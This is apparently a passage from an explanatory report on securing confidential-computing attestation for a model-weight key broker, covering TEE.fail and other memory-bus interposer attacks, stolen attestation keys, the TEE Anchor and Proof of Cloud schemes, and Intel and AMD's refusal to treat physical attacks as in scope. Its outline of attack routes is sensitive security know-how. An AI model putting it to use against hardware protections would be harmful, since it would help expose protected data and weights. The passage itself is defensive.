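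A verifier should also require ciphertext hiding where the AMD processor supports it. Without it, the host can use software alone to watch encrypted pages change and look for repeated values. Schlüter and Shinde cite CipherLeaks, an earlier attack that used a VM's encrypted registers to infer information about running programs. TEE.fail still worked with ciphertext hiding on, because an interposer records the traffic outside the processor.

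*TEE Anchor* describes how an organisation could publish its list of known chips as a set of certificates:

1. The organisation verifies the manufacturer's evidence for each of its machines and reads the chip's unique identifier.
2. It signs a certificate for that identifier and publishes it.
3. A verifier appraises the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip identifier in the evidence matches one of the organisation's certificates.

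This check works even against someone with a stolen attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, so the thief can't use the key to impersonate another chip. The organisation's certificates name chips instead of signing keys because firmware updates change the keys. In tests of the prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX and SGX. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke a key.

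Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX. AMD's VLEK ties a report to a cloud provider but not to a single chip, so an owner who keeps a list of approved chips should require the VCEK.

A chip's certificate shows which organisation registered it, but not where the chip is. If someone steals or secretly moves a registered server, its certificate remains valid until the organisation revokes it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that comes closer to showing location. According to *TEE Anchor*, the scheme links the VM's report to a TPM outside the VM, which the cloud provider certifies as its own.

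*TEE Anchor* objects that this takes longer, about 300 milliseconds with a virtual TPM and 550 with a physical one, and that it introduces the TPM's own weaknesses. The delay hardly matters for a weight key that the broker releases once per launch. The TPM's weaknesses are a more serious objection, because researchers have attacked TPMs without physical access. Both schemes also depend on the honesty of whoever issues the certificates.

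### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't regard the bus attacks as failures of their products. Intel says attacks with an interposer are outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and it issued no CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. After TEE.fail, it said its position hadn't changed. In its bulletins *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both refer to the threat model in AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP, which customers could read before they bought the processors.

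Schneier replies that physical access is the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. A customer uses an enclave because it doesn't want to trust the operator, and the operator owns the building. The operator's staff can open a server during routine maintenance, and the equipment for the attack costs less than many replacement parts.

The manufacturers promised protection only against what a cloud provider does through software. A buyer who hears that confidential computing keeps data from the provider could easily miss that limit. It also affects customers who trust their own provider, because an attacker can take a key from a server in someone else's building and use it to sign a convincing report about the customer's server.

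An owner who fears only remote intruders can accept the manufacturers' threat model if the broker admits only known chips and the firmware has the fixes for the RMP attacks. If the threat includes the operator's own technicians, the owner needs to control who can open the servers, for example by keeping them in a locked cage under its own guards or running the model in its own building.
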